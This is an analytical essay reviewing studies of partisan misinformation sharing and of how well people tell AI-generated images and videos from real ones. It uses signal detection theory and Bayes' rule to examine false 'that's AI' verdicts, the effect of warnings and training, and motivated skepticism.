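### Who shares more false content

Partisans who call the other side gullible usually point to what it shares, and the American parties do differ on that measure. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users around the 2020 election. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Social media users' actions rather than biased policies could drive differences* explains that conservative users had shared more misinformation, which could account for Twitter suspending more of them even if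 its rules were neutral.

Much of this research relies on fact-checkers, journalists or academics to decide what is false, and a conservative could object that those people lean left. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) instead uses community notes on X, which are rated helpful only when contributors with differing views approve them. Between January 2023 and June 2024, 13,658 notes rated helpful were on posts by Republicans and 5,911 were on posts by Democrats, a ratio of 2.3 to 1.

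Republicans had written 60% of the posts on which somebody proposed a note. Posting volume doesn't explain the gap, because Democrats had written the larger share of a random sample of English-language posts. Democratic contributors probably didn't produce it by targeting Republicans either. The requirement for agreement across political lines should have reduced any unfair excess, but the Republican share rose to 70% among the notes that passed.

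The ratio doesn't account for how many people saw each post, and contributors can only correct what they notice. If Republicans wrote more of the most widely read posts on X in those years, that would explain part of the difference. It seems unlikely to explain all of it, since studies using other methods found a difference in the same direction. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* reports that 5.9% of Republican politicians' links led to untrustworthy sites in 2016–2018 and 11.3% did in 2020–2022, compared with under 1% of Democratic politicians' links in both periods.

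Experiments in which researchers chose the posts provide a counterexample. *The Misleading count* tested a way to discourage people from sharing partisan misinformation and found that American Republicans and British Conservatives were less willing than Democrats and Labour voters to share the posts they saw. Saying in a survey that you would share a post is different from sharing it, but the result raises the possibility that the difference on real platforms depends partly on what each side comes across there.

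### Who shares more AI images

Most of that false content had nothing to do with AI. In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) looked specifically at AI material in posts about the American election from July to September 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify almost 2.5 million images, and about 12% of those it could process were labeled AI-generated.

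To find the heaviest spreaders, researchers scored each account by the largest number *h* for which it had posted at least *h* tweets with AI images that each got at least *h* retweets. An account with ten such tweets, each retweeted at least ten times, scores at least 10. They read the profiles of the top 1%, 128 accounts, by hand and classed 64 as right-leaning and 24 as left-leaning. The other 40 had no clear affiliation.

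These numbers would mean little if most influential accounts on X leaned right anyway. The best comparison would be with accounts that spread ordinary photographs, but Chen and colleagues didn't report the politics of those accounts. When they applied the same method to AI-written text, the heaviest spreaders split almost evenly, 77 on the right and 74 on the left. So the lean among image spreaders probably reflects something about AI images and the people who like them, as well as the make-up of X.

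In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on images from 187,778 posts in the week of the federal election. They use "deepfake" for any AI-generated image, including jokes and artwork. The detector flagged 9.2% of the images from right-leaning accounts and 3.9% of those from left-leaning ones, but the gap varied a lot between platforms.

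| Platform | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|
| X | 6.5% | 9.7% |
| Bluesky | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| All platforms, including Reddit | 3.9% | 9.2% |

More than half of the left-leaning posts came from Bluesky, where AI images were rare, while 94% of the right-leaning posts came from X. If left-leaning accounts had kept their rate of AI images on each of the three platforms but had posted on them in the same proportions as right-leaning accounts, their overall rate would have been about 6.2%. Platform choice therefore accounts for roughly two fifths of the gap, leaving about three points.

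The figures for Bluesky are uncertain. In a test on images from the same data, the detector wrongly flagged 0.8% of real ones. It flagged only 2% of images on Bluesky, so false alarms could make up about 40% of those flags, enough to hide a small difference between left and right.

More recent evidence from the United States also points to more sharing on the right, since Republicans sponsored most of the AI political ads that the Wesleyan Media Project counted before the midterms. But those ads show why sharing is a poor measure of gullibility, because the campaigns that commissioned them knew how they were made.

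### Why sharing more doesn't mean believing more

The number of fakes a person shares depends on several things, and a simple formula separates them:

shares = *N* × [*b* × *p* + (1 − *b*) × *q*]

Here *N* is the number of fakes the person sees and *b* is the fraction they believe. They share a fake they believe with probability *p*, and one they don't believe with probability *q*. Only *b* measures how easily the person is fooled. Researchers who count shares observe the left side of the equation and can't work out *b* from it.

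Suppose a typical member of one party sees 40 fakes a month and believes 10% of them, while a typical member of the other party sees 10 and believes 30%. If each shares half of the fakes they believe and no others, the first shares two a month and the second shares 1.5. Members of the first party share more fakes, even though they are harder to fool, because they see four times as many.

People who knowingly share fakes, for a laugh or to annoy opponents, raise *q*. Hostility to the other party can also make people share more. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* cites evidence that partisans are more eager to share content that criticizes the other side, and that negativity towards Democrats appears mostly in lower-quality outlets. A conservative looking for an attack on Democrats would then end up with a less reliable source more often than a liberal looking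 for an attack on Republicans, even if the two were equally credulous.

Totals also depend on a small number of accounts. In the 2024 data from X, about 10% of image sharers shared 80% of the AI images. Chen and colleagues found that the heaviest spreaders were more likely than other sharers to behave like bots, and a post from an automated account doesn't show that anyone believed the image. The activity of sixty-four prolific accounts is therefore poor evidence about the judgement of tens of millions of Republican voters.

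Many of the images could not have fooled anyone. Livernoche and colleagues classed 49.4% of the AI images in their Canadian data as benign or non-political, and some of those were only edited logos. AI images of all kinds received 0.5% of the views on X. Realistic fabricated images, which might have fooled people, were less common but drew more views than most of the political categories.

### Who is worse at telling real from fake

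Measuring *b* requires showing people from both parties the same items and asking which are real. Researchers have done this many times with news headlines. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 31 American experiments, with 11,561 participants and 256,337 judgements. Democrats were better than Republicans at distinguishing true headlines from false ones, by 0.42 on a scale where guessing would score 0 and the average participant scored 1.19. Republicans were also slightly more inclined to call any headline true.

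The results for false headlines give some support to Democrats who think Republicans are easier to fool, but not to Republicans who think the reverse. The difference is an average, so it is weak evidence about any particular opponent. The estimate for analytical thinking (0.66) was larger than the one for party. Older people did better than younger ones, which doesn't fit the stereotype of the gullible boomer that Joe Rogan's critics used against his audience.

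Democrats and Republicans were both readier to call a headline true when they agreed with its politics, whether or not it was true, but this agreement had no clear effect on their ability to tell true headlines from false ones. A set of false headlines that mostly flatter Republicans will therefore make Republicans look worse. The main set in *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* had that imbalance, but the researchers also found that Democrats did better with a balanced set. Democrats were no better than Republicans at knowing how reliable their own judgements were.

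The party gap may not apply to AI pictures. A reader can often reject a false headline by knowing something about politics or about the outlet that published it. That knowledge helps less with a realistic picture of a plausible event, such as the rescue of an airman. The evidence from bots is only slightly more relevant, since it involves judging whether an account is what it appears to be. In the experiments by Yan and colleagues, Republicans were slightly less accurate than Democrats at that task, but accuracy depended much more on how hard the accounts were to tell apart than on party.

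## How well people can tell, and how sure they are

If half the pictures on a test are AI-generated, someone who calls every picture AI-generated scores 50%, and so does someone who calls every picture real. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a person tends to believe fakes or to reject real footage, which is what partisans argue about. Psychologists separate these tendencies with signal detection theory, a method for studying how people make yes-or-no judgements from uncertain evidence.

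### Measuring ability and suspicion separately

The method starts from two rates. The hit rate is the share of AI-generated items that people correctly call AI. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine items that they wrongly call AI, so each false alarm is a sincere but mistaken claim that an item is fake.

In the theory, every picture gives a viewer some impression of artificiality. The impression is stronger on average for AI pictures, but the two kinds overlap, and the viewer says "AI" whenever it passes a certain threshold. Two formulas describe the viewer:

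d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the viewer tells AI from real, and a viewer who can't tell them apart scores 0. The criterion, c, measures which answer the viewer favours. It is negative for someone who says "AI" too readily, positive for someone who says "real" too readily, and 0 for someone equally prone to both mistakes.

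Suppose a viewer has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, which gives a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. She then reads a frightening article about deepfakes and becomes more suspicious of everything. Her hit rate might rise to 93% and her false-alarm rate to 31%. Her d′ would still be 2, and only c would have changed, to −0.5. Someone who counted only the fakes she caught would think she had become better at spotting them.

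*Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* applies this distinction to politics. Its 1,800 participants judged images drawn from a pool of forty that had circulated on social media, half of them AI-generated and half authentic photographs, with equal numbers favouring each American party. They called 58.83% of the images AI. They were right about 81.81% of the AI images but only 64.14% of the photographs, which means a false-alarm rate of 35.86%. The z values are about 0.91 and −0.36, so d′ is about 1.27 and c about −0.27. (These values describe the group as a whole, and averaging each participant's own scores would give slightly different ones.)

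The participants could tell real images from AI-generated ones fairly well, but they tended to label too many as AI-generated, which the paper calls AI attribution bias. They made this mistake more often with photographs that clashed with their politics. Older adults did worse than younger ones, although they had done better in the studies of news headlines. The stereotype of the gullible boomer therefore has more support for images than for text.

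### How often "that's AI" is right

Somebody who reads the comment "That's AI" under a picture wants to know how likely it is to be correct. The hit rate can't answer that, because it describes only pictures that are AI-generated. The answer also depends on how common such pictures are, and Bayes' rule combines the two:

chance that a picture called AI is AI = (hit rate × share of AI pictures) ÷ (hit rate × share of AI pictures + false-alarm rate × share of genuine pictures)

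If viewers judged 1,000 pictures, half of them AI-generated, at the rates from the political images, they would correctly call 409 of the 500 AI pictures AI and wrongly call 179 of the 500 photographs AI. About 70% of their "AI" verdicts would be right. If only 100 of the 1,000 pictures were AI-generated, the viewers would catch 82 of them but also call 323 of the 900 photographs AI, so only about 20% of their "AI" verdicts would be right.

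| Share of pictures that are AI | "AI" verdicts that are right | "Real" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 78% |
| 30% | 49% | 89% |
| 10% | 20% | 97% |
| 1% | 2% | 99.7% |

The viewers are equally skilled in every row, but an "AI" verdict becomes less reliable further down the table because more of the pictures are genuine and can be mistaken for AI-generated ones. Slightly more than 30% of pictures would have to be AI-generated for such a verdict to be more likely right than wrong. Chen and colleagues classed about 12% of the images in the 2024 election posts they studied on X as AI-generated, and at that share 24% of "AI" verdicts would be right.

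All of this assumes that the experiment's rates carry over to ordinary feeds, which they may not. Asking people whether a picture is AI-generated probably makes them more suspicious than they are when scrolling. People might also judge differently depending on how many fakes they see. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, by Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, tested this in 2024 by fabricating either 20% or 80% of the political speeches that participants judged. The proportion had no significant effect on how well participants told real speeches from fabricated ones, though fakes were less convincing then.

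Another difference is that participants in an experiment judge every picture, while people online comment on the few that provoke them. Online verdicts should be right more often than those in the table if people comment because they noticed an error such as a sixth finger, but could be right less often if they comment because they dislike what the picture shows.

Some researchers have avoided telling participants in advance that they might see fakes. In *Diverse Misinformation*, Lovato, St-Onge and colleagues (2022) told 2,016 people that they would rate the communication styles of people in two short clips, and asked only afterwards whether the clips were fake. Groh and colleagues report that these participants were 51% accurate, barely better than guessing, even though the deepfakes came from a data set several years old.

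In a more recent British experiment, reported in the University of Warwick working paper *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025), 2,870 adults read a real article about protests in California. Some saw it with the original press photograph, and others with a closely matched image from OpenAI's DALL·E. Nobody mentioned AI images to them beforehand. Afterwards, 47.2% of those who saw the photograph without a credit said it was AI-generated, as did 45.8% of those who saw the AI image without a label, so their answers gave no information about which image they had seen. When the real photograph carried a credit naming the photographer and agency, 42.9% still said it was AI-generated.

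The 47.2% probably includes many readers who were guessing rather than convinced the photograph was fake, because they had to answer yes or no from memory, without an "unsure" option. It also comes from a single photograph. Readers who took the image for AI were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the photograph was genuine, and they thought less of the outlet's quality. Adena and colleagues conclude that the belief lowers demand. But they didn't assign beliefs at random, and readers who already distrusted the outlet may have been quicker to suspect its photograph.

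### Do people generally lean towards "AI"?

Most other recent tests don't show the bias toward one answer found with political images. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 Americans silent videos of everyday scenes, half of them made with OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time and favoured neither "real" nor "AI-generated". Young adults judging faces in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) were much more accurate and also favoured neither answer.

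Viewers of the public-speaking clips tested by Shykula and colleagues clearly leaned towards answering "real", as did people judging pictures of everyday life in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025). The table compares these results with those for political images. Its last column applies Bayes' rule to each result, assuming one item in ten is AI-generated.

| What people judged | AI items called AI | Real items called AI | c | "AI" verdicts right at one in ten |
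|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political images | 81.8% | 35.9% | −0.27 | 20% |
| Portraits | 84.7% | 14.3% | 0.02 | 40% |
| Everyday videos | 61.5% | 36.6% | 0.02 | 16% |
| Everyday pictures | 58.3% | 20.0% | 0.32 | 25% |
| Public-speaking videos | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.32 | 20% |

People therefore don't show the same AI attribution bias with every picture. But the last column stays below 50% even for viewers who lean towards "real", because a false-alarm rate of 14% is enough to make most "AI" verdicts wrong when nine in ten items are genuine.

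How readily people call a picture fake seems to depend partly on what it shows. Sarfraz and colleagues found that people judged only about 48% of real clips of natural scenery correctly, much worse than for real clips overall. Half of all the clips were AI-generated, but participants called only about 46% of them AI-generated, so the averages don't support the general bias towards assuming that clips are synthetic that the researchers describe. The political images may have looked unusually artificial, or people may expect more fakery in politics. Comparing experiments that used different pictures can't separate these explanations.

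People's accounts of their own suspicion are also an unreliable guide to how they judge pictures. *Bridging the Gap* asked participants which answer they favoured when they couldn't decide. Of those who had judged everyday pictures, 70% said "AI", as did 89% of a second group who had judged less ordinary scenes. Yet both groups had called about 80% of the genuine pictures real, and the second group had recognised only 40% of the AI ones.

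The three recent video tests all used silent clips, so their results may not reflect how well people judge a politician's speech. Groh and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 64% for silent video to about 86% for video with sound when voice actors supplied the fake speech. In another of their experiments, people recognised 83% of deepfakes with an actor's voice but only 72% of those with a computer-generated voice, and synthetic voices have improved since.

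### Confidence

Xue and colleagues asked participants beforehand how many of the 18 videos they would judge correctly and where they would rank among 100 American adults. Participants also rated how certain they were after each video. On average, they expected to get 61.9% right and got 62.5%. But they put themselves at the 63rd percentile, about 13 points above their average rank in the sample. People seem to know the task is hard but think it is harder for others, much as they think other people are worse at recognising false news.

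The accurate average prediction hides large errors in both directions.

| | Worst quarter | Best quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Videos judged correctly | 45% | 82% |
| Score they expected | 59% | 64% |
| Percentile they reached | 13th | 90th |
| Percentile they expected | 59th | 67th |
| Average certainty per video | 62% | 67% |

The worst quarter was overconfident on every measure and the best quarter was underconfident. Psychologists call this the Dunning–Kruger effect. Luck accounts for part of it, though it is commonly read as a sign that unskilled people don't know they are unskilled. On a test of only 18 videos, the scores of equally skilled people would still have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, compared with the 13.7 that Xue and colleagues observed. Many people in the worst quarter were therefore unlucky as well as unskilled. Their 45% is worse than tossing a coin,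 and on a second test they would probably score closer to the 59% they had expected.

Luck matters less to someone deciding whether to trust a confident comment. The best and worst quarters of participants differed by 37 points in accuracy but only 5 in certainty, so people's certainty is a poor guide to their accuracy. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) found the same with still images in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*. Confidence had a correlation with accuracy of 0.12 for AI images and 0.16 for real ones, so it explained less than 3% of the variation in accuracy for either.

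*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) hypothesizes that people are overconfident because they remember the fakes they caught and don't notice the ones that fooled them. This is plausible online, where people usually aren't told whether they judged correctly. It would also apply to false alarms, since someone who dismisses a genuine clip as AI may never learn of the mistake and may count it as another fake caught.

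In the experiment by Xue and colleagues, people who said they knew a lot about AI, or used it often, judged the videos more accurately than others but also overestimated their ability by more. Republicans were less accurate than Democrats but rated themselves about as highly. This is some evidence that the party gap in judging headlines extends to AI video, but these videos showed scenes such as cooking and wildlife, and party loyalty may affect how people judge political footage differently.

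People who were more confident than their accuracy justified were also more willing to send friends a video they thought was real, and less willing to send one they thought was AI-generated. These findings are correlations, and participants gave all their answers within moments of one another, so overconfidence may not have caused the differences in willingness to share.

### What warnings do

Chesney and Citron expected warnings about deepfakes to make people more doubtful of real and fake media alike. In signal detection terms, that would lower c, the threshold for calling something fake, without changing d′, the ability to tell fake from real. Better discernment would raise d′.

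*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two survey experiments in which warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to believe that political videos were fake, even when the videos were real.

In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) tested a warning about newer AI tools on 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a false news story in which a court convicts Vladimir Putin of war crimes. A second group watched a similar video about making art, including a poem, and a third watched nothing. Everyone then saw four genuine news items and four false AI-generated ones, each a headline with a picture, and judged whether each event had happened.

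The disinformation video raised the odds of a "fake" verdict by 16%, which would turn a rate of 50% into about 54%. The researchers found no sign that the increase was limited to the false items. Sensitivity was very low in every group, averaging 0.15, and the video didn't improve it. Many viewers wrote that the video had scared them, and some said they didn't know "what to believe anymore".

The evidence that this is blanket doubt is weaker than the paper's title implies. When Tulin and colleagues calculated c for each person, the three groups didn't differ significantly. The increase appeared only in an analysis of individual verdicts, which seems to have treated them as independent even though each person gave eight. That would make a chance difference look more reliable than it is. The video also gave no advice on recognising fakes, so there was little reason to expect it to improve anyone's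 judgement.

Watching AI-generated videos may make people doubt genuine ones, even without a warning about fakes. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 100 participants videos clearly labeled as AI-generated, and showed the others videos made by people. Everyone then watched another set of videos, all made by people. Those who had seen the AI videos reported more doubt about whether the later ones were authentic, and less confidence in their own judgement. If the same happens in social media feeds, a realistic AI video, even one honestly labeled, could make the next genuine clip a little easier to dismiss.

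### What lessons do

Geissler and colleagues compared five short lessons on recognising AI images, using data from 1,112 Americans. People without a lesson recognised 61.3% of AI images. Written tips about common errors, such as impossible hands, raised this to 68.8%, and the same tips with example pictures raised it to 74.3%. Neither an explanation of how image generators work nor practice with feedback made a clear difference. After two weeks, the remaining advantages were no longer statistically significant.

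Geissler and colleagues' experiment did not show that the lessons maintained trust in real images, although they say it did. Recognition of real images was 84.0% without a lesson and 80.0% with the illustrated tips. The interval around that difference ran from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 9, and their test for "no meaningful change" was inconclusive for every lesson.

They then repeated the experiment with 561 new participants, and the results show why it helps to calculate both d′ and c. The last two columns come from the group averages.

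| Lesson | AI images recognised | Real images recognised | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 83.3% | 1.45 | 0.24 |
| Game of spotting errors | 77.7% | 74.8% | 1.43 | −0.05 |
| Illustrated tips | 81.1% | 83.1% | 1.84 | 0.04 |

The game and the illustrated tips both helped people recognise more AI images. But the game's players also rejected more real images, so their d′ barely changed. The illustrated tips improved discernment, with almost no increase in rejections of real images. In this second experiment, some of that improvement lasted two weeks.

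On a test with equal numbers of real and AI images, the game would look harmless, because players get better at spotting AI images but worse at recognizing real ones, by nearly the same amount. In a feed where one picture in ten is AI-generated, people who had no lesson would judge about 82% of pictures correctly, and people who played the game about 75%. A lesson that teaches suspicion can therefore make people wrong more often, even though they catch more fakes.

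*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier lessons on recognising AI-generated faces that also made people worse at recognising real ones. In one, accuracy rose by nearly 20 points on AI faces and fell by 5 on real ones. Kamali and colleagues tried to avoid this in their own lesson. In 2024 an expert spent half an hour showing 32 US intelligence analysts the typical flaws of AI images. The expert also included real photographs with blur or compression damage, so that the analysts would not treat every oddity as proof of AI.

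Kamali and colleagues report that analysts' accuracy on real images rose by 14.2 points after a lesson, but that figure appears to be a mistake. Half the analysts judged image set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other half did the reverse. The 14.2 points are the difference between the two groups' changes in accuracy. Since both groups took the lesson, its effect cancels out of that difference, which mostly reflects how hard each set was. The lesson's effect is better measured by comparing trained and untrained analysts on the same images. The paper's regression results show that accuracy on real images went from about 67% to 71% for set A and from 61% to 63% for set B. Accuracy on AI images rose by about 8 points.

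The lesson still seems to have worked. Sensitivity rose by 0.36, and the criterion's small shift towards "AI" wasn't statistically significant. The analysts caught more fakes without rejecting more genuine photographs, so teaching people about fakes doesn't have to make them doubt everything. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because every analyst took the lesson and the second half had no untrained comparison group. The AI images came from generators available by 2024, and a lesson built around their flaws may help less with newer images that lack them.

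## Why people doubt real footage that hurts their own side

Many of the people who called the genuine clip of Alex Pretti AI-generated were upset by what it showed. One explanation for their mistake is motivated skepticism, which means holding unwelcome evidence to a stricter standard than welcome evidence. Viewers who would accept a video they liked at a glance will search one they dislike for a warped hand or an odd shadow, and in a blurry clip they may well find one.

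### How researchers measured the double standard

The best-known test in politics predates deepfakes and used written arguments. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports two experiments with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University in New York. The students answered questions about their views on gun control or affirmative action, then read four arguments for the policy and four against it, and rated the strength of each from 0 to 100. Taber and Lodge took the arguments from campaign groups and party platforms, and edited them to be about equally long and complex. They told the students to set their feelings aside, and warned them that they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

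The students still rated the arguments they agreed with as stronger. That alone doesn't prove a double standard, because somebody may support gun control because the arguments for it seem strong to her. Taber and Lodge therefore also used a computer to time the students' reading without their knowledge. On average, the students spent only a second or two longer on arguments they disagreed with, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But students who knew a lot about politics, or who felt strongly about the issue, spent 25–50% longer on those arguments.

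In the second experiment, students also wrote down their thoughts about four of the arguments. They wrote far more about the ones they disagreed with, and nearly all of it was criticism. This is the most direct evidence of a double standard, since the students searched for faults mainly in arguments against their own views.

In another task, students could open eight of sixteen hidden arguments, each labeled with the group that had supplied it. The students who knew most about politics picked their own side's arguments 70–75% of the time, although the instructions asked them to be even-handed. Their views also became more extreme. In the group that rated arguments about affirmative action, the most knowledgeable third ended about 27% further from the middle than they started, after reading equal numbers of arguments for and against.

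Students who knew little or had weak opinions mostly showed much less bias. Taber and Lodge's explanation is that knowledge helps people attack unwelcome arguments. If the same is true of footage, someone who has read a lot about the flaws of AI video could use that knowledge to dismiss a real clip. A later paper, *Bayesian or biased?*, casts some doubt on this. It reports little sign that analytic thinking magnifies political bias, and people who scored higher on analytic thinking ended up with beliefs closer to an unbiased benchmark. However, analytic thinking is not the same as political knowledge, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

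### Real videos and deepfakes

For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) ran two experiments on the same 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020, using deepfake videos they had made with a professional actor and industry partners.

In the first experiment, participants scrolled through a feed that looked like Facebook's, with real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about the candidate Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip or a text headline. Others included a comedy sketch by her impersonator, a genuine attack ad, or nothing extra. In one of the invented scandals, according to Digital Content Next, Warren calls Joe Biden a paedophile.

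The video was no more convincing than the audio or text. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, 42% of those who saw the deepfake believed it, compared with 44% for the audio and 42% for the text. In an earlier version of the paper, quoted by Nieman Lab, the figure for the video was 47%, and 30% believed the comedy sketch, which openly showed an impersonator. So a good part of the belief in the deepfake probably had little to do with its quality. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe the scandal, but within each party the format made little difference.

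Participants in the second experiment judged whether each of eight news videos was real or a deepfake. Their success varied greatly by clip. Only 21% recognised a deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial remark about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% recognised one of President Trump announcing his resignation. People apparently relied heavily on whether the event was plausible.

Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on the deepfakes. They differed on the real clips.

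| Real clip | Democrats who believed it | Republicans who believed it |
|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president | 20% | 50% |
| Trump urging caution about COVID-19 | 58% | 81% |
| Trump getting the name of Apple's Tim Cook wrong | 87% | 51% |

The first two rows are WashU's figures for the final article. The third comes from the earlier version, which had 22% and 58% for the Obama clip and 60% and 82% for the COVID-19 clip. The figures changed little between versions, apart from an eight-point drop among Republicans for the Obama clip.

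Half of the Republicans didn't believe the Obama clip either, and they had no obvious wish to protect him. Party loyalty may explain the 30-point gap, but it can't explain all of the Democrats' doubt. The COVID-19 clip didn't embarrass anyone. It showed Trump giving advice that most Democrats agreed with, yet Democrats were the ones who doubted it. They may have disliked seeing an opponent look responsible, or the speech may not have sounded like the Trump they knew.

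Party loyalty also affected how people judged the real photographs in *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*. Participants who were more open to evidence against their own views judged both photographs and AI images more accurately, while knowledge of generative AI helped mainly with the AI images. Teaching people how image generators work may therefore do little to help someone who rejects a photograph because of its politics.

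Deepfakes have become much better since 2020, but Democrats, Republicans and independents still seem to be about equally bad at spotting them. TechBuzz News (2026) reported on a study in which each group recognised only 15–19% of the deepfakes they saw.

### What people wrote about two recordings in Sudan

Online comments show what people bring up unprompted, whereas survey respondents are all asked whether a clip is real. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, analysed just over a hundred of the most-liked comments on each of two X posts about Sudan. Since April 2023, Sudan's army, led by General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group whose leader is known as Hemedti.

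In one post, from March 2024, the Israeli news presenter Jonny Gould shared an AI-generated recording in which Burhan seemed to order attacks on civilians. In the other, from July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that an authentic leaked recording of him talking with two other people was AI-generated.

Mohamed first sorted the comments by whether they trusted the post, distrusted it, treated the truth as beside the point, or didn't indicate a view. Each distrustful comment then got one to three labels for its reasons. The distrustful category covered doubts about either the recording or the post's claims about it, so a commenter who thought the Burhan recording was genuine but rejected Gould's account of it was grouped with one who called the recording fake.

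By this measure, 82.1% of the comments on Gould's post were distrustful and 9.4% were trusting. Mohamed writes that only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI, but that figure must be a share of the labels, because the percentages for all the reasons add up to 100 even though a comment could have several. The percentages fit a total of 146 labels on 87 distrustful comments, including 15 for AI, so about 17% of the distrustful comments mentioned AI, still a small minority given that the recording was AI-generated.

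The commenters had easier ways to reject the post. The most common reason, with 37% of the labels, was distrust of Gould, whom some accused of taking money from the paramilitaries or spreading Israeli propaganda. Others disputed his facts, such as his false claim that Burhan leads the Muslim Brotherhood. About 24 people argued with the caption without disputing the recording. One defended the order to occupy buildings by saying the buildings were near military sites. The deepfake had fooled at least some of these people, but their support for the army kept them from drawing the conclusion Gould wanted. That support might not protect them from a fake that made the army look good.

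Commenters on Ardol's post discussed AI much more. Of the 105 commenters, 91.4% distrusted his statement and only two accepted it. Nearly half of the distrustful comments argued that AI could not have made the recording, for instance because the voices overlapped in ways that the software of the time couldn't produce. A few added that nobody would bother to fake a man so unimportant. Many of these commenters plainly disliked Ardol and wanted the recording to be real, but they were right that it was.

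The clearest Sudanese case of people rejecting real footage concerns Hemedti. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread a false story that he was dead and said that new videos of him were AI-generated. Mohamed cites a survey by the fact-checking organisation Beam Reports of 378 people who had seen a video of him after hearing that he was dead; 47.4% disbelieved the video or weren't sure about it. Many Sudanese had reason to wish him dead, but anyone who sincerely believed the reports of his death also had good reason to doubt a new video of him, however they felt about him.

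### Starting from different beliefs

The Hemedti case suggests a rival explanation, in which both sides weigh a clip in the same way but start from different beliefs. Bayes' rule shows how this works if it is written in terms of odds:

odds that the clip is genuine after watching = odds before watching × likelihood ratio

When a clip looks real to a viewer, the likelihood ratio measures how strongly that suggests the clip is genuine. It is the share of genuine items that look real divided by the share of fake ones that do. In the experiment with political images, the ratio was about 3.5 (64.1% ÷ 18.2%). Suppose the same ratio holds for a damaging clip of a politician that looks real to two viewers.

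The first viewer dislikes the politician and thought beforehand that such a clip had an 80% chance of being genuine, or odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 3.5 gives 14 to 1, or about 93%. The second viewer admires the politician and put the chance at 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. Multiplying by 3.5 gives 7 to 3, or 70%. The viewers end up about 23 percentage points apart even though both gave the clip the same weight.

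The two viewers disagree more openly if the clip looks fake to both of them. In the same experiment, genuine photographs looked fake about 0.44 times as often as AI images did. With that ratio, the first viewer's estimate of the chance that the clip is real would drop to 64%, and the second's to 23%. She would say the clip is probably real, he would say it's probably AI, and each might accuse the other of ignoring the obvious.

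A biased viewer can reach almost the same estimate. Suppose a third person starts at 60%, but because he dislikes what he sees, he gives the clip's realistic look a ratio of only 1.5, treating it as much weaker evidence than it is. He finishes at 69%, almost where the admirer finished without any bias. If a survey records only their final answers, researchers can't tell which man was biased. This is one reason to take seriously the argument of Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, that the usual study designs often can't show that political motives caused the result.

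Taber and Lodge had some sympathy for the view that their students were being reasonable, since a carefully formed opinion may deserve more trust than new information from political opponents. But they argued that a person who distorts all new evidence to support what they already think can't learn from it.

A starting belief doesn't have to be reasonable either. The admirer's 40% may come from years of following the politician closely or reading only friendly news. The calculation shows that he weighed this clip fairly, but not how he formed his opinion of the politician.

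Different starting beliefs fit some of Barari and colleagues' results very well, and would explain why nearly everyone rejected Trump's resignation and hardly anyone questioned Clinton's remark about taxes. They don't easily explain why the parties differed only on real clips. In the example, the two viewers disagree whenever a clip looks fake to both, which happens more often with deepfakes than with real footage, so the gap between the parties should be larger for deepfakes. Motivated skepticism doesn't easily explain the result either, because people with a double standard should also be more likely to reject deepfakes that hurt their own side, and so should spot them better than their opponents do.

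One possible explanation is that viewers remembered the real clips from the news, whereas nobody had seen the deepfakes before. Barari and colleagues expected the coverage to help everyone recognise the real clips, since outlets on both the left and the right had reported the events. But Republicans had probably seen the Obama clip more often than Democrats had, and a viewer who remembers a clip from the news doesn't need to inspect it. The deepfakes may also have divided the parties less sharply because a dull comment about taxes gives neither side much to deny.

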